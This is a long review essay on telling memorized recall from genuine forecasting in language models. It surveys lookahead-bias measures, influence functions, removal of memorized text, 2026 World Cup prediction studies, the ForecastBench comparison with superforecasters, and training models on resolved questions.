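Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure recall separately for each event and then check whether it affects the forecast. They give a model a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model should answer "up" or "down" only if it remembers, and "unknown" otherwise. The question contains no news or prices, so the model has very little to base a forecast on.

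Gao and colleagues use the probabilities the model gives to the three words. The lookahead propensity, or LAP, is the total probability of a definite answer:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

One test used Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters and a training cutoff in December 2023. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318 percent. Given only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up".

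LAP was at least 0.95 for 23 percent of the company-days between 2012 and 2023, and for 42 percent the model gave almost all its probability to "unknown". The model stopped giving definite answers after the cutoff, and LAP stayed below 0.0001 on all 7,806 questions about 2024.

A model can give a definite answer without accurately recalling what happened. In 2020, the average LAP was about 0.88, but it would be remarkable if the model had recalled nearly nine out of ten daily price movements. Across all the years up to the cutoff, the direction it gave predicted returns only weakly. A one-standard-deviation shift toward "up" went with a return 0.03 standard deviations higher. A high LAP therefore seems to reflect how readily the model answers about a heavily reported period as well as what it recalls.

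The second step checks whether recall also influences forecasts from news. Gao and colleagues represent a forecast as

forecast = μ(X) + γ × L × ε

L is how much of the outcome the model has stored, and they use LAP for it. ε is the part nobody could have predicted, as in Sarkar and Vafa's formula. If γ is zero, the model doesn't use its memory when it forecasts, however much it has stored. If γ is positive, the more of an outcome the model has stored, the more accurate its forecast should be.

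The model read headlines about companies and judged whether each was good, neutral or bad for the share price. When LAP was zero, each step up this scale was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher. When LAP was one, the difference was 0.30 points. The increase was statistically significant (t = 3.64), which suggests that memory improved the forecasts.

However, headlines may be more informative on days when a company is heavily covered in the news. If the model is also more likely to give a definite answer about those days, forecasts and LAP would show the same relationship without any recall. The increase was no longer statistically significant in 2024 (t = 1.06), but LAP varied so little by then that a real relationship with a cause other than recall would have been almost impossible to detect.

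The 2024 data provide stronger evidence that the model can forecast. Returns were still 0.44 percentage points higher for each step from bad to good news, although the model couldn't have read about those days in training. At least some of its earlier success therefore probably came from forecasting. Gao and colleagues' method can show that recall contributes to a set of forecasts, but it doesn't measure how much.

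The same approach could work for football. A researcher could ask a model who won each match, giving only the teams and the date, and then have it forecast the same matches from previews. Better forecasts for the matches it recalls would suggest that memory was helping, as long as those matches weren't easier to predict than the others.

*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses recall as a benchmark. One of its tests builds an investment portfolio entirely from a model's recall of past currency returns. Comparing the model's forecasts with this portfolio helps isolate any predictive power that doesn't come from memory.

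### Tracing answers to training documents

All these methods infer recall from a model's answers. Researchers with access to the training text can also estimate which documents made an answer more likely. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) does this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

The most direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how its answer changes. That would be far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with an influence function:

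influence of document x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

∇L(x) describes how the loss on the document depends on each of the parameters, and ∇f describes how the log probability of the answer depends on them. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move if the document had slightly more weight in training. A document has a large positive influence if learning to predict it also makes the answer more likely.

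Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers to 40 simple math questions and 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is. They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
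| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The influential documents tended to explain or apply the relevant method. For the 20 questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included a formula or a computer program for calculating slopes in 16 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. Many steps of the mathematical solutions appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but they weren't especially influential.

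Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, but this was mostly not true of factual questions. One would expect this if the model stores each fact separately but uses one procedure for many calculations.

The answers to factual questions also appeared in influential documents in Spanish and Portuguese, whereas Gaber and colleagues had found almost no transfer between English and Arabic in small models.

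The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training text, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the influential documents they found were so clearly relevant and because similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the same pattern. The estimates also depend on several approximations and leave out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

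If a model is recalling the result of a match, reports of that match should be among the training documents that most influence its answer. If it is forecasting, the influence should be spread over many documents about other matches and about how to predict them, and mostly the same documents should matter for different fixtures. But a single preview of the match could also strongly influence a real forecast, so researchers would have to check whether the influential documents state the result.

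### Removing memorized text from a model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested recall by finding and removing parts of a model that only a few passages depend on, then measuring which abilities declined.

Their method relies on curvature, which here means how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change in a particular direction. Changing the parameters along a direction that stores one passage greatly increases the loss on that passage but hardly affects the loss on other texts, so the direction's curvature averaged over many texts is low. The average is higher for a direction that helps with many kinds of text.

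Merullo and colleagues split the parameters in three late layers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model into components. They estimated each component's average curvature by multiplying how strongly ordinary text activates its input by how much the loss depends on its output. They kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60 percent of the total, and removed the rest.

Before the change, the model could complete nearly all of a set of memorized passages word for word. Afterwards, it completed 3.4 percent. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

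| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text to read | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages and quotations | 3–16% |

When a text contained the answer to a factual question, the model could still find it about as well as before. Its difficulty with the other factual questions therefore probably came from poorer recall rather than trouble understanding them.

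But the removed components contained more than memorized text. Removing them made the model's predictions of ordinary text worse by about 0.26 bits per token and hurt arithmetic more than factual recall. In one problem about sheep, the changed model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the original model memorized many sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use.

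Accuracy fell much less on frequent facts than on rare ones. It fell by 78 percent on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest kinds of fact in the test, but changed very little on the largest cities of countries and the lead singers of bands. A frequent fact helps predict many different passages, so the components that store it may have high average curvature, like those for a general skill.

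This makes the method hard to apply to famous results. If a model can still name Argentina as the 2022 World Cup winner after the change, the fact may have been stored too widely for the method to remove. Worse predictions on obscure matches are also hard to interpret, because the model might have lost either the results themselves or the ability to compare two teams' records.

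## Predictions of events that have not yet been reported

A model can't recall the result of a match that hasn't started. It can predict the result only from what it has learned about other matches, from evidence it reads at the time, or by luck. Testing a model on future matches also doesn't require it to follow an instruction to ignore later knowledge, which models often fail to do.

### The 2026 World Cup

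*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Before each match, every model received the same files on the two teams, could search the web, and made seven predictions about the 90 minutes of normal play. Including answers to some questions about the whole tournament, the models made 4,494 scored predictions.

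| Prediction | Average accuracy of the models | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Win, draw or loss | 63.9% | 64.4% (bookmakers' favorite) |
| Result after a handicap in goals | 54.5% | 53.8% (bookmakers' favorite) |
| More or fewer than 2.5 goals | 56.9% | 53.8% (most common answer) |
| Whether both teams score | 55.0% | 54.8% (most common answer) |
| Odd or even number of goals | 49.4% | 50.0% (guessing) |
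| Result at half-time and full-time | 32.7% | 11.1% (guessing) |
| Exact score | 13.5% | 13.5% (most common score) |

The models predicted match results no better than someone who always backed the bookmakers' favorite, largely because they backed the favorite themselves in 86 to 90 percent of matches. Their large apparent advantage in predicting half-time and full-time results together is over a weak baseline. That baseline guesses evenly among nine combinations, although the one in which the favorite leads at half-time and wins is far more likely than most of the others.

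Each model predicted between 8 and 14 draws, while 27 matches were level after 90 minutes. Wang and colleagues see this as a kind of conservatism, but forecasters who have to name a single result should rarely name a draw, even if they know exactly how common draws are. In the earlier example with 1.5 and 1.2 expected goals, a draw had a 25 percent chance, less than a win for either team. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, asked seven models for probabilities during the same tournament. The models gave draws an average of 24.7 percent, close to the actual share, which the two studies put at 26 and 28 percent.

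Wang and colleagues' models got 86.5 percent of results right in the round of 32 but only 8.3 percent in the semi-finals, the third-place match and the final. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how unequal the teams are, not on how much information about them is available. That is plausible, but the 8.3 percent figure comes from only four matches, and the bookmakers' favorite failed to win any of them in normal time.

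The models did better on questions about the tournament as a whole. They named 62 of 72 group winners correctly, and three of the six picked Spain as champion. Each team plays three matches in its group, so luck in single matches partly evens out and the stronger team finishes first more reliably. The models also made the same mistakes. When Schröder and colleagues asked for group winners under 28 combinations of model, prompt and web access, all 28 forecasts chose Portugal in a group that Colombia won.

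### What the models knew without searching

Schröder and colleagues collected 8,736 match forecasts, half of them from models that could not search the web. Their Brier score sums the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The table compares forecasts made a day before kickoff with two simple baselines and the bookmakers' last odds. The base-rate score is calculated from the results in Wang and colleagues' study.

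| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three results | 0.667 |
| Base rates for the tournament | 0.645 |
| Models without web access | 0.535 |
| Models with web access | 0.512 |
| Bookmakers' closing odds | 0.498 |

Web access improved the score by only 0.023. Without it, the models already achieved about three-quarters of the bookmakers' improvement over base rates. All seven models came out before the tournament began, so their parameters could not contain any of the results. The models must therefore have learned some kind of process model. It could be a simple one, since a rough estimate of each national team's strength would explain most of the improvement.

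Late news seems to have added little. Forecasts with web access improved by 0.005 between the start of a tournament stage and the day before the match, and by another 0.002 in the next 22 hours. Some of the benefit of searching may have come from reading other people's forecasts. Models with web access mentioned betting markets or odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often than models without it, and recent form 68 points more often. But the explanations don't show which information changed the forecasts, and the study didn't test web access with the odds removed.

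This makes the best result hard to interpret. Two hours before kickoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro with web access scored 0.497, nearly level with the bookmakers' 0.498. It may have worked out similar probabilities from news about the teams, or found the odds and stayed close to them. The seven models' probabilities were also highly correlated (0.94 on average), and averaging their forecasts improved the score by only 0.005 over a typical model.

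Converted to bits, the loss of the closing odds was 1.22 per match, compared with 1.54 for the tournament's base rates. The odds removed about 0.32 bits of uncertainty per match, nearly twice as much as in Serie A, probably because a World Cup has more matches between very unequal teams. This estimate is rough because 104 matches are a small sample, but most of the uncertainty remained for both the bookmakers and the models.

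### Are models as good as the best human forecasters?

ForecastBench is a continuing forecasting test that covers politics, economics and many other subjects. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have consistently predicted events more accurately than others. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters.

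The test has two types of questions:

- **Dataset questions** come from templates applied to regularly updated data, such as stock prices and economic statistics. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May 2026.
- **Market questions** come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and often concern one-off events. In July, a system built by the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters on them.

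According to the Institute, language models may have an advantage on dataset questions because these reward looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates. Market questions more often require judgment about something new.

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and removes old or irrelevant material. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. Cassi's result shows what this combination can do, but not how much any one model learned about the world during pretraining.

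Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also acknowledges the main objection. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the Institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. It also points out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be answered from a database.

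Good Judgment also argues that nobody has established whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly repeat the market's. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price for each market question, which is in effect the crowd's estimate of the probability. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line*, written under the pseudonym Dominus (2026), calculates how well a system would do by copying. It uses ForecastBench's scale, on which 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores about 50.

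| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have scored higher by repeating the market price than they did by using it in their own forecasts. Of 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's score, because even a system that looked up the latest price would have scored only 72.3, and the displayed price was ten days old by the time forecasts were due. Dominus tested Cassi and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, separately because others had already singled them out.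 Both appeared to improve on the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

A more recent comparison also suggests near parity between AI systems and human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems in a Metaculus tournament. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

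The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but its results do not seem to have appeared yet. In November, Alexander still cited the July report in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans. He lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash, first among the remaining challenges. A statistical shortcut that predicts both events well could still get that question wrong, because the answer depends on whether one event affects the other.

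### Knowledge, evidence and judgment

A forecast can fail because the forecaster missed relevant evidence or gave the evidence they found the wrong weight. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a forecaster's error into these two parts. A leaderboard score doesn't separate them, or distinguish the effect of evidence found during the test from that of knowledge already in the model's parameters.

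The baseline models on ForecastBench give some idea of what the parameters contribute. Without the price, they did little better than a constant forecast of 50 percent, much like the models that Li and colleagues tested on Metaculus questions after their cutoffs. But models without web access came fairly close to the bookmakers on World Cup matches, probably because a national team's strength changes slowly and many texts mention it, so a model can still use what it learned a year earlier. Whether a government will fall this month depends mostly on events after the cutoff.

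About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. Such questions are easy for anyone who knows the current situation but hard for a model without that information, so a low score from a model given no evidence doesn't show that it would judge the evidence badly.

The effect of reasoning is less clear. Li and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning improved forecasts of events after the cutoff, but neither World Cup study varied how much the models reasoned.

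### A model from 1930

Researchers can also train a model only on old text, so that its training data contains no reports of later events. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Almost a century of known history comes after that cutoff.

They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day" and measured the model's log loss per byte on each one (a byte is roughly one letter). A higher loss means the model gave the text a lower probability. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

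The rise reflects more than failed foresight. The model may have read about the earlier events, in which case part of the rise is lost recall. Later descriptions also contain names and words that hardly existed in 1930, and these can hide almost any difference in foresight. Take the sentence "The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite", which is about 65 bytes long. Someone in 1930 might have expected satellites but could not have guessed that name. If the unfamiliar word needs an extra 20 bits to encode, it adds about 0.3 bits per byte. Knowing in advance whether the Soviet Union or the United States would be first would reduce the total by only about 1 bit, or 0.015 bits per byte.

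A better test would compare two endings that were equally familiar at the time, such as "Hoover" and "Roosevelt" for the winner of the 1932 presidential election. That example wouldn't work for talkie, because its training data accidentally includes some later text. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of World War II, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

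Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Such text can get in when a library record has the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction. Newer AI-based software for turning scanned pages into text also sometimes inserts modern facts. Leaked text makes later events less surprising to a model, so it could make the model look better at foreseeing them than it is.

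### A new model for every year

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a program collected them. A page collected in 2015 can't describe an event from 2016, even if the date printed on it is wrong. On headlines about companies, each model's surprise started to rise around its own cutoff. The headlines' vocabulary changed little from year to year, so new words are a smaller problem here than for talkie.

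Yan and colleagues then asked the models whether each of 61,290 headlines was good, neutral or bad for a company's share price. In one version, each model judged only headlines from the year after its cutoff. In the other, the 2024 model judged headlines from every year, including many whose consequences it could have read about. They measured, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), how much the next day's return rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's rating.

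| Model used for each headline | Difference in next-day return |
|---|---|
| Cutoff in the previous year | 28.3 basis points |
| Cutoff in 2024 | 33.0 basis points |

A small model that could not have read the outcomes still predicted returns, so most of the effect doesn't require recall. This result shows that the model can recognize good news for a company. That ability is a useful process model, even if it includes little about how markets work.

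Yan and colleagues also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. To calculate it, they estimated

return = β₁ × earlier rating + β₂ × (2024 rating − earlier rating) + other terms

and interpreted a positive β₂ as a sign that the 2024 model had used later information. But the same equation can be written as

return = (β₁ − β₂) × earlier rating + β₂ × 2024 rating + other terms

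β₂ is therefore positive whenever the 2024 model's rating adds anything useful to the earlier model's. It could do so without any recall, just as a second person's reading of a headline would usually improve on one person's alone. The direct difference of 4.7 basis points is a better guide to the effect of recall, although the 2024 model also did slightly better on general language tests. Comparing two models that both had cutoffs before the headlines would show how large the premium is when neither can recall anything.

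### Training on questions after they resolve

Researchers can also train forecasters on past events, as long as the events happened after the model's cutoff. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers that earn a high reward more likely. For forecasting, the reward depends on the probability the model gave to what happened. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B this way, giving it only information from before each event. Training improved its Brier score by 27 percent and halved the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. The trained model also outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

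At the start of training, the model can't recall the outcomes, so it has to forecast them. But each reward also reveals what happened. Suppose a model has to predict who will become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. Rewarding the answer "Yulia Svyrydenko" may improve the model's judgment by strengthening the reasoning that led to her name. Or it may strengthen a link between the office and her name, leaving the model with a memorized outcome that would help with later questions about Ukraine's government.

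Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, took several precautions against this. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, most of which have names or places as answers. They trained Qwen3 models on events up to April 2025 and tested them on events from May to August, using different news sources. The models could read only articles published at least a month before a question's resolution date.

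The reward combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score. For an answer given with probability q, the second part was

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right, and −q² if it was wrong

A confident wrong answer loses almost a full point, while an answer given a probability of zero neither gains nor loses. Rewarding accuracy alone made the probabilities less reliable, and rewarding only the Brier score discouraged the model from attempting hard questions.

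Some generated questions hinted at their own answers. When Chandak and colleagues left these hints in, training made the model's forecasts worse, possibly because it learned to rely on hints instead of evidence. When they removed the hints, training made their 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger commercial models.

Testing on later events rules out direct recall, but a model may still improve partly because training gave it newer knowledge rather than better judgment. Qwen3 usually treated 2024 as the future before this training, so questions about early 2025 may have taught it recent news that was still useful in May. The articles it could read probably reduced this advantage, since they also contained recent news. A stronger control would train a second copy of the model on the same outcomes, written as plain statements, and measure how much it improved.

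There are two reasons to think much of the gain was in judgment. First, the model's probabilities also became more reliable on tests unrelated to forecasting, which knowing more news wouldn't explain. Second, models usually need many exposures to store a fact, and each of these questions covers a particular outcome, while every question rewards sensible probabilities. The second reason is weaker for major events, because a model may see several questions about the same election.

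Newer studies also train models to search for evidence. Ye and colleagues have a model forecast the same event on several dates before it resolves, so that one outcome gives feedback on forecasts made with different amounts of information. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) took a model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time and trained it in a single pass over more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, at about 5 percent of the cost of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. The difference is too small to show which model forecasts better. But a model of this size probably stores far fewer facts than Claude, so the result suggests that practice in finding and weighing evidence can make up for much of what it hasn't memorized.
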